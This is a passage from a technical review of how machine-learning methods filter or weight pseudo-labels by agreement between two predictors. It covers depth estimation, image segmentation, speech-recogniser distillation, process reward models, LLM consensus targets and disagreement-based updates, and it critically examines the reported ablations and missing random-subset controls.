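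Xiao and colleagues tried priors from four models on seven indoor scenes with 215 to 779 photographs each. They measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher is better. Without a prior, the PSNR was 24.20 decibels.

| Source of the prior | Depths within 25% of the truth | Change in PSNR, prior applied everywhere | Change in PSNR, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-2 | 98% | −0.03 | +0.30 |
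| UniDepth V2 | 98% | +0.12 | +0.33 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 96% | +0.01 | +0.33 |
| Marigold | 41% | −0.52 | +0.11 |

The drop of 0.52 decibels corresponds to about 13% more squared error in the images. Even the most accurate prior didn't improve the images when the loss applied everywhere. A depth that is 10% off counts as correct in the second column, but it is far too coarse to improve a surface that hundreds of photographs have already located precisely. All four priors still made the scene's depth more accurate on average. With Marigold, the relative error fell from 0.180 to 0.164 while the images got worse. The priors seem to have fixed some large errors while adding error in many places that were already nearly right.

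Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the depth loss only where the scene model is inconsistent with itself. They render depth from the real camera and from an imaginary camera slightly to one side, then project the second depth map back into the first view. If the two depths at a pixel differ by more than a threshold, or no projected depth lands there, the blobs don't yet form a consistent surface, so the method applies the depth loss. Otherwise it ignores the loss. This reverses the usual mask, which ignores the loss where predictions disagree, because a conflict here is evidence against the model rather than the target.

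A variant of the method with flat blobs reached a PSNR of 21.56 without a prior on nine scenes with only 16 to 39 photographs each. Applying the prior everywhere lowered the PSNR to 21.42, while applying it with the mask raised it to 21.66.

An unmasked loss that compares how depth changes between neighbouring pixels gave a larger gain, to 22.09. A depth model often gets these changes right even when its absolute depths are off. Using this more reliable part of the target at every pixel helped more than masking pixels. With about three times as many photographs, the full method and the unmasked prior scored practically the same (25.29 and 25.28).

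This mask can miss errors because both depths come from the same scene model. If the model reconstructs a blank wall as a smooth surface half a metre too far back, the depths from the two cameras still agree, so the mask withholds the prior where it would help.

### Keeping half the pixels

The ratio rule and the scene check use disagreement to decide where a separate depth target should apply. In *3D-PL*, Yen, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler mask on pseudo-labels. They first trained a depth network on computer-generated driving scenes with exact depths, then adapted it to real KITTI photographs without using KITTI's depth measurements.

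The network predicts depth for a real photograph, and again for a copy that a style-transfer program has recoloured to look computer-generated. If the two depths at a pixel differ by less than 0.5 m, the prediction for the original photograph becomes a pseudo-label. Otherwise the method ignores the pixel. This rule kept 48.9% of the pixels.

Discarding half the pixels made little difference. The relative error was 0.166 when every pixel supplied a pseudo-label and 0.163 with the mask. A second error measure, which gives more weight to large mistakes, fell by 3%. A network trained only on the synthetic images had a relative error of 0.244, so the pseudo-labels seem to have reduced the error much more than the mask did. However, the first stage of training also uses synthetic images recoloured to look real, and these account for part of that gap.

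Yen and colleagues also varied the threshold in their complete method. The relative error stayed between 0.161 and 0.162 for thresholds from 0.1 m to 3 m, a range that must greatly change the share of pixels kept.

The threshold hardly matters, probably because the targets are the network's own predictions. Such pseudo-labels mostly train the network to keep predicting the same thing, so removing the bad ones helps little. The threshold is also fixed at half a metre, which is 10% of the depth at 5 m but 1% at 50 m, so the pixels it keeps are probably mostly nearby ones, where the network was already more accurate.

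The complete method also changes the targets. It turns the pixels that the mask keeps into points in space, and a separate network trained on the computer-generated scenes fills in the shape. Projecting the result back into the image replaced the pseudo-labels on 43.6% of all pixels and added new ones on 3.9%. The error that emphasizes large mistakes fell by another 4%. The mask again made almost no difference: when Yen and colleagues used all the pixels in this process instead of only the consistent ones, the relative error was 0.161 instead of 0.162 and the other measures were slightly worse.

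### Two networks that label images

Image labelling has no camera geometry to check predictions against, so they are usually compared with those of another network trained for the same task. In *DMT*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2020) first measured how useful a single network's confidence is. They trained a classifier on 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and had it label 1,000 others. It mislabelled 12.9% of them.

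Getting the error rate below 3% required discarding the least confident 60% of the labels. At most 12 of the remaining 400 labels were wrong, so the filter removed about 117 wrong labels and 483 correct ones, or about four correct labels for each wrong one. Some labels in the most confident fifth were still wrong.

Their method, Dynamic Mutual Training, uses two networks. One supplies a label for an unlabelled image, and the other trains on it with a weight that depends on p, the probability that the training network itself gives to that label:

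- If both networks choose the same label, the weight is p^γ₁.
- If they differ and the supplier is at least as confident, the weight is p^γ₂.
- If they differ and the training network is more confident, the weight is 0.

Feng and colleagues always set γ₁ and γ₂ to the same value, between 3 and 5. With a value of 5, a shared label gets a weight of 0.77 if the training network gives it a probability of 0.95, but only 0.17 if the probability is 0.7. If the training network prefers a different label, p is below 0.5 and the weight is below about 0.03. The weights therefore nearly remove every conflicting label, whichever network is more confident, and the last two rules differ only slightly. For matching labels, the weight depends only on the training network's confidence.

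The most informative ablations came from the task of labelling each pixel of an image with its object class. Feng and colleagues used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 21 classes, and labelled only a small share of the photographs. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent.

| Training method | 1 image in 20 labelled | 1 image in 50 labelled |
|---|---|---|
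| Labelled images only | 61.9 | 56.3 |
| Pseudo-labels without weights | 65.1 | 62.3 |
| One network labels for itself, with weights | 69.4 | 66.5 |
| Two networks, weight equal to p | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Two networks, complete method | 70.2 | 68.4 |
| Complete method, zero-weight labels replaced | 70.2 | 68.4 |

The third row tests independence directly, because it differs from the complete method only in that a network trains on labels from its own earlier state. This version has most of the complete method's advantage over unweighted pseudo-labels. Using a separate second network added 0.7 points with more labels and 1.9 points with fewer. Each figure comes from one random choice of labelled images, and repeated runs of similar experiments varied by a few tenths of a point, so the 0.7 is less certain than the 1.9.

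Feng and colleagues attribute the single network's success to its changes during training. The learning rate is fairly high and the images vary in scale and cropping, so the network soon differs from the version that produced the labels. The formula suggests that much of the benefit could also come from weighting by confidence, which doesn't need a second network.

In the last row's experiment, Feng and colleagues switched the target instead of ignoring the pixel where the training network was more confident in a different label, using that label as the new target. This made no measurable difference, plausibly for two reasons. Such cases usually made up fewer than 5% of the labels, and the network's own answer can't correct it, whereas ManyDepth's replacement came from a network without the faulty input.

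On CIFAR-10, the weights helped more when the pseudo-labels were worse. They raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.5% with 1,000 labelled images, but only from 94.0% to 94.2% with 4,000. This fits the earlier calculation that a mask removes more good labels for each bad one as the targets improve.

### Ignoring disputed pixels, or hiding them

*Inconsistency Masks* (Vorndran and Roeck, 2024) uses the simplest comparison. Two teachers label every pixel, and any pixel with conflicting labels goes into the mask, with no confidence threshold. The method removes the masked pixels from the targets and also paints them black in the image, so the student never receives them.

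In their first set of experiments, they trained small networks from scratch with 10% of the images labelled. The baseline closest to the method used the same kind of teachers but combined their predictions instead of masking the pixels where they disagreed. Scores are overlaps in percent.

| Images | Labelled only | Labelled only, with strong augmentation | Combined teachers | Inconsistency mask |
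|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 67.1 | 72.4 | 69.0 | 72.3 |
| Underwater scenes | 35.7 | 43.2 | 37.1 | 44.3 |
| City streets | 32.0 | 37.4 | 35.0 | 40.7 |

Vorndran and Roeck conclude that filtering out disagreement is much better than averaging it away. The gaps of 3 to 7 points are large, but they don't measure the effect of ignoring a loss, because the method still gave disputed pixels a training label. It labelled them "uncertain" in the underwater and street images and as background in the skin lesion images.

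The combined teachers also marked a lesion only where they all agreed, so the two methods had nearly the same targets on skin images. The difference in their results on those images probably comes from the blacked-out pixels and from an extra rule that discards an image when the disputed area is larger than the lesion. The table gives the best test result from three runs, which favours methods whose results vary a lot.

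Strong augmentation, which means training on distorted copies of the labelled images, did about as well as the mask on skin lesions and nearly as well on underwater images, without any unlabelled data. The runs with the mask used no augmentation. When Vorndran and Roeck added it and used larger networks in later rounds, the scores rose to 73.9, 45.4 and 42.7.

A second set of experiments, added in a later revision, did ignore the loss on disputed pixels. Vorndran and Roeck started from several strong methods for labelling Cityscapes. They used two checkpoints from one training run as the teachers and trained another student only on the pixels where the checkpoints agreed. The score rose in every case. With one image in 16 labelled, it went from 72.5 to 74.5 for U²PL and from 80.7 to 81.0 for UniMatch v2, a 2025 method built on a very large pretrained network. With half the images labelled,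 the gains were 0.5 and 0.2 points respectively.

These gains are consistent, but the extra round of training uses a different loss function and a lower learning rate as well as the mask. A run with the same extra round and no mask would show how much of the 0.2 to 2 points comes from removing disputed pixels.

Adding a third or fourth teacher rarely helped in the small-network experiments. When all teachers must agree, each extra teacher can only remove more pixels, and teachers with the same design, trained on the same few labelled images, probably make many of the same mistakes.

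In one underwater photograph, as in Wang and Zhou's experiments, the predictors grew more alike before they became right. After the first round, the mask covered most of a diver and the blurred edge of a reef. After the second, it had shrunk, exposing more of both, but the teachers now agreed that the exposed part of the diver was a fish. They corrected the diver in the third round and most of the reef in the fourth.

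The size of the mask also matters. Vorndran and Roeck shrink the mask to remove specks and then expand it to add a margin. This worked on images of 768 × 768 pixels, but the same setting lowered the score on street images of 208 × 416. They blame the shrinking step, which at that size often erased whole poles and traffic signs.

### Repairing the doubtful regions

A method can try to supply a better label for a pixel instead of ignoring it, which can lose information. ManyDepth could take this label from a network that didn't share the faulty input. Such a network is rarely available for image labelling, so *RePL* trains one.

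The data are laser scans of streets, divided into small cubes called voxels. The method treats a voxel's label as reliable only if the teacher and student predict the same class and each prediction is among that network's most confident for the scan. It blanks out the other labels. A third network, the refiner, receives the scan and the reliable labels and fills in the blanks. The student trains on both the teacher's reliable labels and the refiner's replacements, so every voxel is still used in training.

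The refiner learns mainly from the labelled scans. There are few of these scans, and the teacher makes fewer mistakes on them than on new ones. *RePL* therefore hides extra labels at random, and mixes parts of labelled and unlabelled scans so that the teacher makes more varied mistakes. On purely unlabelled scans, the refiner learns only which classes are implausible.

Repair improves the labels if the refiner is right more often than the teacher on the doubtful items. In the earlier bird example, when 20% of the targets were wrong, the mask flagged 278 photographs and 80 of their labels were correct, so a refiner with more than 29% accuracy on them would help. When only 2% were wrong, about 98 of 118 flagged labels were correct, so the refiner would need more than 83% accuracy on mostly difficult photographs. *RePL* derives its own condition for improving on the teacher's labels and reports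 that its refiner clearly meets it.

The paper's more general argument is weaker. It states that predicting labels Y from a scan X and extra information T is never harder than predicting them from X alone:

H(Y | X, T) ≤ H(Y | X)

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about Y. The inequality is true, but when T is a fixed teacher's prediction, T depends only on X, so it adds no information beyond X and the two sides are equal. The teacher's labels may still make the task easier for a network of limited size trained on few examples, but experiments have to test that.

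Liu and Liu's *When Confidence Fails* also avoids losing the doubtful regions. Their method sets a separate boundary between reliable and unreliable predictions for each image, then randomly hides some of the reliable pixels from the network. To label the hidden pixels, the network has to use the doubtful areas around them as context. Inconsistency Masks instead paints over the doubtful areas. This protects the student from confusing input, but it also removes borders and unclear objects from the images, and the student will encounter those again when it is in use.

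### How different the two predictors are

Depth estimation offers more chances for an independent check than image labelling does, because depth can be estimated from several kinds of evidence, such as the size of a familiar object, the shift between frames and the observed flow. Two labelling networks usually work from the same evidence and differ only in their training. However, not every depth method makes an independent check.

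| Work | The two predictions | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Depth from matching two frames, and from one frame | Videos, camera-motion estimates, kind of loss |
| Um and colleagues | Observed flow, and flow implied by depth and camera motion | Video frames |
| Xiao and colleagues | One scene's depth from two camera positions | The whole scene model |
| Yen and colleagues | Depth for a photograph and a recoloured copy | The whole network |
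| Feng and colleagues | Labels from two networks with different starting weights or labelled images | Network design and unlabelled images |
| Vorndran and Roeck | Labels from two networks, or two checkpoints of one run | Training data, and sometimes the run itself |
| *RePL* | Labels from a network and a running average of its weights | Almost everything |

Comparing two predictions reveals only the errors that change with whatever differs between them. Recolouring a photograph reveals a depth network's dependence on colour and texture, but if the network misjudges a car's distance because the car is unusually small, it will make that mistake in both versions. Comparing two checkpoints reveals labels that were still changing late in training, but not mistakes that the network made early and kept.

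ManyDepth's checker is more independent because a single frame doesn't show whether a car is moving. The single-frame network therefore predicts similar depths for parked and moving cars, and training on the parked ones makes its estimates for the moving ones more accurate. This should not help with objects that nearly always move in the training videos. If the car ahead always travels at the camera's speed, both networks learn to predict that it is very far away, so they agree.

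Making the two networks more independent may also reduce accuracy. For image labelling, Feng and colleagues usually started their two networks from weights pretrained on different datasets. With only 100 to 200 labelled images, one set of weights was clearly better, so they started both networks from it and gave them different subsets of the labelled images instead. A second network started from the worse weights would have disagreed with more of the first network's mistakes, but also with more of its correct labels.

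## Experiments that drop whole examples

An image mask can discard a moving car and keep the road around it. Filters for speech and text usually keep or drop whole examples, so a few doubtful words can remove an entire recording or solution from training.

Dropping examples where the two predictions disagree leaves cleaner targets, but fewer of them, and favours examples that are easy for both predictors. Comparing the filtered run with a run on a random subset of the same size separates the effect of which examples were kept from the effect of having fewer. This control matters most when the filtered run only matches a run on all the data, because a random subset might have done so too. If the filtered run does better, the selection almost certainly helped, since having fewer examples rarely improves a model by itself.

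### Whisper checked against existing transcripts

Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, shrank the Whisper speech recogniser into a student model about half its size. They used Whisper to transcribe 21,170 hours of speech from nine public datasets and trained the student on the resulting text. The datasets already had transcripts, but their formatting varied, so they served only as a check. After putting both texts into a common form, Gandhi and colleagues discarded a recording if the word error rate between them exceeded a threshold. The caption projects did the reverse, training on the existing text and using a recogniser to check it.

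They trained one student at each of seven thresholds, for 10,000 steps each. The last three columns give each student's average word error rate, its rate on recordings from the same sources as the training datasets, and its rate on recordings from new sources.

| Threshold | Data kept | Average | Familiar sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 13.4% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 93.8% | 12.1% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
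| 40% | 88.1% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 13.1% | 7.3% |
| 15% | 68.0% | 11.7% | 13.0% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 54.6% | 11.4% | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 39.7% | 11.4% | 12.6% | 7.3% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from removing the worst 6.2% of the data. In those recordings, Whisper's text and the transcript had almost nothing in common, because either Whisper had invented a passage or the transcript belonged to different audio.

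The stricter thresholds helped mainly on familiar sources and added almost nothing on new ones. This is possibly because a strict filter keeps recordings where Whisper's output happens to match a dataset's transcription conventions, such as whether to write down false starts, and the test transcripts from that dataset follow the same conventions.

Gandhi and colleagues chose a 10% threshold. They reasoned that a loose threshold leaves mistranscribed and invented text in the training set, while a strict one discards more data and keeps only the easiest recordings. Thresholds of 5% and 10% gave the same average error, but the 10% threshold kept 55% of the data and the 5% threshold kept 40%. They also say that a looser threshold might have worked better with longer training. Their final models trained for eight times as long as these trial runs, so 10% may have been stricter than necessary.

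They didn't try training on a random 55% of the data, but another of their experiments suggests that this would probably have raised the error slightly. Training on a 64% sample of the dataset raised the average error by 0.2 points, and training on 32% raised it by 0.4. The result for the whole dataset in that experiment is identical to the 10% row above, so the samples presumably came from filtered data. Dropping examples by disagreement, in contrast, lowered the error by 2 points.

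A percentage threshold also tends to remove short recordings more often than long ones. At 10%, a single differing word removes any recording of fewer than ten words, while a 20-word recording can contain two and still be kept. If the texts differ on 5% of words, independently of each other, the filter keeps 77% of five-word recordings and 92% of 20-word ones. X-AuT keeps only exact matches, so it tends to remove long recordings more often.

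The final student ran 5.8 times as fast as its teacher, Whisper. On short recordings from new sources its error rate was 10.1%, against Whisper's 9.1%, but on long recordings its error rate was slightly lower (11.6% against 11.7%) because it inserted fewer words that nobody had spoken. That would be expected if the filter kept Whisper's invented words out of the training data. The student also had a much smaller decoder, the part that writes the text, so the filter may not be the only cause.

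### A recogniser that checks its own labels

In *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, Matsuura and Mimura (2026) had no trusted text, only 90,000 hours of Japanese speech collected from the Internet and the text that accompanied it. They trained a recogniser on all of this data, used the recogniser to transcribe the same recordings, and measured the character error rate between its output and the original text. The rate was 2.9% or less for a quarter of the 72 million recordings. It was 100% or more for over 3 million, where the text had nothing to do with the speech.

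They then trained the recogniser for another 100,000 steps on only the recordings below a threshold, trying thresholds from 0 to 90% as well as no filter. Thresholds between 20% and 40% worked best on all the test sets, with a relative reduction in error rate of up to 6.4%. Thresholds of 10% or less brought little improvement, although those labels were presumably the cleanest. The pattern was the same after further training on carefully transcribed speech.

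Two examples, translated from Japanese, show how the threshold affects which recordings are discarded. In one, the label was "but where the knee bends", but the clip started partway through "where". The recogniser left out the missing part, and the error rate was 25%. In the other, the label was correctly "sardine" but the recogniser output "starting", for an error rate of 11.5%. A threshold of 10% discards both recordings, 20% discards only the one with the bad label, and 30% keeps both.

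The recogniser had already trained on the labels it was checking. Matsuura and Mimura argue that it probably did not memorise the wrong ones, because it had 117 million parameters and went through the 72 million recordings only about three times. Their argument is reasonable for isolated mistakes but not for consistent ones, such as subtitles that always leave out the same filler words.

Matsuura and Mimura did not compare the thresholds with random subsets of equal size, but a later stage gives a useful substitute because every training set was the same size. To adapt the recogniser to speech recorded in cafés, in museums and beside roads, they drew 500,000 recordings at random from the data that passed each of four thresholds and trained it further on each set. The error rate was 38.4% with recordings that matched exactly, 37.3% at a threshold of 10%, 36.8% at 20% and 36.7% at 30%. Without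 this stage it was about 37%, so training on the exactly matching recordings made the recogniser worse.

All four sets had the same number of recordings, so that number doesn't explain the result. The set of exact matches may have contained fewer hours of speech, because exact matches tend to be short. It also consisted entirely of speech that the recogniser already transcribed perfectly, which is poor preparation for recognising speech in a noisy café. Choosing the 500,000 recordings that sounded most like the target speech worked better than choosing at random at every threshold. The best result was 35.3%, at a threshold of 30%.

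### A filter that knows the answers

*Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* uses an oracle to test how much a perfect filter could achieve. The oracle relies on human transcripts, which would not be available in practice, but the researchers had them for about 24 hours of police radio from each of two cities. It discards any pseudo-label with a word error rate above 20% against the human transcript. Each recogniser then trains on its own remaining pseudo-labels. The results below are for Qwen3-ASR, the stronger of the two recognisers tested.

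| Filter | Baltimore: hours kept | Error in kept transcripts | Error on test | Chicago: hours kept | Error in kept transcripts | Error on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 36.1% | – | – | 34.4% |
| None | 23.7 | 39.4% | 36.0% | 23.9 | 35.6% | 31.5% |
| Log-probability | 23.6 | 39.4% | 35.6% | 23.9 | 35.9% | 31.5% |
| Language-model judge | 16.1 | 33.4% | 35.0% | 18.2 | 28.8% | 30.5% |
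| Oracle | 5.6 | 9.9% | 32.8% | 9.2 | 11.4% | 27.0% |

The recogniser's confidence was nearly useless. The log-probability filter removed about four minutes of audio in Baltimore and almost none in Chicago. Another method, which weights each word by the recogniser's probabilities and attention scores, made the Baltimore result worse than no training (37.2%). The judge, which has no access to the audio, lowered the test error by about 1 point compared with no filter, between a fifth and a third of the oracle's improvement.

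The oracle discarded more than three-quarters of the Baltimore audio and still gave the best result. Looser versions kept more data but did worse. Allowing errors of up to 40% doubled the hours of Baltimore audio kept, and the test error rose from 32.8% to 33.9%.

This seems to contradict Matsuura and Mimura, who found that a filter could easily be too strict. But the oracle never drops a correct transcript, so making it stricter removes only transcripts with mistakes, while a stricter filter based on a fallible recogniser also drops more correct ones. The police transcripts were also much worse to begin with, so there was more to gain from cleaning them.

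A recogniser can improve by training on its own output, possibly because it learns from the clear recordings which words police use, and this helps it with the unclear recordings. After training on transcripts that the judge had passed, Qwen3-ASR made fewer mistakes on radio codes and on call-sign words such as "Charlie" and "Robert".

The study did not include a random 5.6-hour subset for comparison. This matters little here, because the full 23.7 hours of unfiltered Baltimore transcripts barely improved the recogniser, and a random quarter of them would hardly have done better.

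The researchers ran the procedure for three rounds in all, retranscribing the Baltimore audio with the improved recogniser before each new round of judging and retraining. The judge passed 16.1 hours in the first round and 18.9 in the third, while the error rate in the transcripts it passed rose from 33.4% to 36.6%. The transcripts seem to have become more plausible but not more accurate.

The study used two recognisers but didn't filter one's output by comparing it with the other's. It did train each on the other's transcripts, after the judge had screened them. In Baltimore, where the two were about equally good, training on Whisper's transcripts brought Qwen3-ASR to 33.7%, compared with 35.0% when it trained on its own. In Chicago, where Whisper was much worse, training on Whisper's transcripts brought it to 32.6%, compared with 30.5% on its own.

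### Agreement among three recognisers

Rangappa, Carofilis and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest comparison with random selection, in *Efficient Data Selection for Domain Adaptation of ASR*. They transcribed call-centre conversations and Fisher, a collection of telephone calls, with the speech recognisers Whisper, Zipformer and Parakeet. For each segment, they averaged the character error rates between the three pairs of transcripts, and they kept segments with an average below 5%. They then fine-tuned Whisper and Zipformer on 100 hours of the kept segments, on 100 random hours, and on all the data. The table gives the word error rates.

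| Training data | Whisper, call centre | Whisper, Fisher | Zipformer, call centre | Zipformer, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 17.9% | 15.6% | 16.2% |
| 100 random hours | 13.3% | 16.0% | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| 100 hours of agreement | 12.2% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 14.6% |
| All data | 12.3% | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |

Training on the 100 hours chosen for agreement beat training on the random hours by 1.1 to 1.9 points in every column. It also did at least as well as training on the complete data, which was 7,500 hours for the call centre and about 1,800 for Fisher. There was only one random draw, but the gaps are large and consistent.

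Between 15% and 20% of the call-centre audio passed the filter, so finding 100 suitable hours would require transcribing only about 500 to 700 hours with all three recognisers.

*Better Semi-supervised Learning for Multi-domain ASR Through Incremental Retraining and Data Filtering* (Carofilis, Rangappa and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, measured how clean the selected transcripts were by checking Zipformer's output against human transcripts for 100 hours of Fisher. The 17.7 hours that passed the filter had a word error rate of 5.6%, compared with 27.8% for the rest. At least 72% of the words spoken in the discarded hours were therefore transcribed correctly, but the filter discarded them because it can't drop part of a segment.

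Carofilis and colleagues report that their complete method reduced the error rate on the call-centre test by 22.3%, from 13.9% for a baseline trained once on random segments to 10.8%. Most of the reduction came from adding the data in four stages and transcribing all the audio again at each stage with the improved recogniser. Doing this with random segments lowered the error rate to 11.3%, and selecting segments by agreement lowered it by another 0.5 points.

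In a single round of training, selecting segments by agreement lowered the error from 13.9% to 12.3%. Selection helped less in the staged method, which reached 11.9% on Fisher with random segments and 11.6% with selected ones. Repeated transcription improves the random segments' labels too, so a filter has less to remove. Human transcripts of the selected recordings gave 11.2%.

Carofilis and colleagues also tried choosing the segments with the highest average log-probability, which gave 13.8% in the single round, almost the same as random choice. So for selections of equal size, agreement between recognisers was a much better criterion than one recogniser's confidence.

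Waheed, Kadaoui and colleagues (2024), in *uDistil-Whisper*, found something similar for Arabic. They followed the Distil-Whisper recipe but checked against the output of a second recogniser, SeamlessM4T, instead of transcripts, which are scarce in many languages. They compared several filters that each removed roughly a quarter of the data. The figures are average word error rates on five test sets for two sizes of student.

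| Filter | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 40.1% |
| Whisper's uncertainty (entropy) | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| Agreement with SeamlessM4T | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Agreement with true transcripts | 40.0% | 35.3% |

Waheed and colleagues did not test a random subset, but their uncertainty filter is a rough substitute because it removed the same amount of data using a weak criterion. For the smaller student, the uncertainty filter was slightly worse than no filter, while filtering by agreement with a second recogniser did as well as filtering with true transcripts. For the larger student, even the uncertainty filter helped, and agreement added 1.3 points. Agreement was also better than Whisper's confidence at identifying badly wrong transcripts, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.68.

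### Two ways to find the first wrong step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution to catch mistakes before the final answer. Training one requires a label for every step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared two automatic ways of labelling the same 860,000 solutions to maths problems. Monte Carlo estimation restarts the solution from each step eight times and labels the step correct if any attempt reaches the known answer. The other method asks a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge each step.

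The two methods should make different mistakes. Monte Carlo estimation marks a bad step as correct if the model recovers from it later, and marks a good step as wrong if the problem is so hard that all eight attempts fail. The judge can miss an error. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where both methods agreed on the location of the first error, which was about 40% of them.

They tested the resulting models on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step or say that there isn't one. The benchmark's score combines success on flawed and flawless solutions. Training on all the Monte Carlo labels gave 40.1, and training on all the judge's labels gave 46.5. Models trained on only the 40% where the two agreed scored much higher than those trained on the Monte Carlo labels and about as high as those trained on the judge's. Training on human labels for a different set of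 264,000 solutions gave 56.5.

The filtered set's advantage over the Monte Carlo set seems to come mostly from the judge's labels, which were already better before filtering. The two labels are the same on every remaining solution, so the filtered set is just 40% of the judge's dataset, and the Monte Carlo labels only determined which 40% to keep.

The filter may have improved the labels enough to make up for losing 60% of the data, or the judge's dataset may have been so large that any 40% of it would have done as well. Training on a random 40% would have shown which, but Zhang and colleagues did not try it. The filter shortens training, but both methods must first label all 860,000 solutions.

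The filter may have dropped good labels on hard problems. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels reported errors in 59% of the flawless solutions to olympiad problems, compared with 3% for the model trained on the judge's labels. If the Monte Carlo labels were that harsh, the filter removed many hard-problem solutions that the judge had labelled correctly.

Zhang and colleagues later released a model of the same size, also trained on filtered data, that scored 73.5. Filtering the 860,000 solutions had only brought the score to about that of the judge-trained model, 46.5, so something besides the filter must account for much of the later improvement. The later model's lead over the judge, which scores 61.2 when asked to do the task directly, therefore may not show that agreement adds something the judge lacks.

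### Other models' consensus as the reward

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used agreement to decide which of a model's own solutions to train it on. The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that solved 55% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 easier, school-level word problems from GSM8K. Liu kept up to two solutions per problem that matched a target answer and fine-tuned the student on them.

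The target was the consensus of three other models, the most common answer among the student's own solutions (self-consistency), or the true answer. Liu then repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. GPQA is the set of graduate-level science questions.

| Student | Target answer | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
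|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Self-consistency | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | Consensus of other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | True answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7B | Self-consistency | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B | Consensus of other models | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B | True answer | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

The consensus raised the small student's MATH-500 score by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for true answers and 1.5 for self-consistency. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the consensus led self-consistency by 15 questions out of 500 and trailed true answers by five. The student also got slightly worse at GSM8K, the kind of problem it had trained on.

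Liu explains the consensus's advantage over self-consistency by saying that the other models' errors are more independent. In a separate test of larger models, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model and 0.47 for models from different families. But the three models in the consensus were also larger than the student, and two of them specialised in maths, so they were probably just more accurate. The 7B results fit this simpler explanation, since the student was about as large as the consensus models and self-consistency did slightly better than the consensus on MATH-500 and GPQA. Those two results contradict Liu's claim that consensus matched or beat self-consistency on every test at this size.

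Liu included no run on random or unfiltered solutions. Such a run would have been especially informative for the 7B model, whose MATH-500 score rose by 8.5 to 10.5 points with each of the three targets. A model without instruction training may gain a lot from any complete worked solutions, right or wrong, because they teach it to finish a problem in the expected form.

The three runs probably also trained on different amounts of data. Self-consistency keeps at least one solution for every problem, because the student's most common answer always appears among its own solutions. The other two targets drop a problem if none of the eight solutions matches, and the dropped problems are mostly hard ones.

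The accuracy of consensus answers also depends on the subject. In another of Liu's tests, four larger models all gave the same answer to 85% of the MATH-500 questions, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA they all agreed on only 13% of the questions, and 77% of those answers were right. Keeping only the questions where all four models agree would therefore give nearly clean targets for competition maths, but for graduate science it would discard most of the questions and still keep many wrong answers.

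### Reasoning data with a random control

*OpenThoughts* (2025) includes the control that the two previous studies lack. It compares ways of choosing question-and-answer pairs for training reasoning models, including majority consensus and random filtering. The scores are averages over tests in code, maths and science, with uncertainties of 0.4 or 0.5.

| Subject of the training questions | Majority consensus | Random |
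|---|---|---|
| Code | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| Maths | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| Science | 35.7 | 36.5 |

Consensus filtering helped with code, but random selection was slightly better for maths and science. After training on maths, consensus filtering scored 62.3 on maths tests and random selection scored 64.8. After training on science, they scored 47.1 and 48.8 respectively on science tests. A possible explanation is that the consensus filter removed hard questions, on which answers tend to differ.

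Selecting examples by uncertainty did beat taking a random subset in *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025). A teacher model wrote the training examples for a task of predicting up-regulation, down-regulation or neither. The filter kept the 10% about which the teacher was least uncertain, judged partly by how consistent its repeated answers were. A student trained on that 10% was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for a random 10% and 52% for all the data.

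This filter checked one model against itself, a method that worked poorly on GPT-4.1's science answers. It may have worked here because so many of the unfiltered targets were wrong. After training on all of them, the student was right only 12% of the time when it predicted up-regulation. With that many wrong targets, even a weak filter can remove more bad examples than good ones.

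## Experiments that train on the disagreements instead

Some methods reverse the masking rule and train only on examples where two predictors disagree. The reasoning is that a model learns little from an answer it already gives, while a disagreement shows that at least one predictor is wrong and could improve.

### Two networks that update only where they differ

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, proposed this rule for classifiers that learn from partly wrong labels. They note that as a network improves in ordinary training, a larger share of its corrections come from wrong labels. Suppose 1,000 photographs each have one of two labels, and a random 200 of the labels are wrong. A network that is still guessing contradicts about 500 labels, of which 400 are correct, so most of its corrections are good. Once it is right on 98% of the photographs,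 it contradicts only about 212 labels, and 196 of those are wrong, so more than nine in ten of its corrections push it the wrong way.

A disagreement mask would drop all 212 photographs, including the 16 with correct labels that the network still gets wrong. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz instead train two networks, updating both on the given labels of only the photographs in each batch where their predictions differ. Two networks that are each right 98% of the time, with independent errors, differ on about 39 photographs, and about 8 of those have wrong labels. The selection doesn't use the labels, so wrong labels stay at 20% of the photographs used for training, compared with 92% of the 212 that the mask would drop. The updates also die out as the networks improve.

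For the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, they proved that the expected number of updates is at most

3(4K + 1) ‖w*‖² / (1 − 2μ)²

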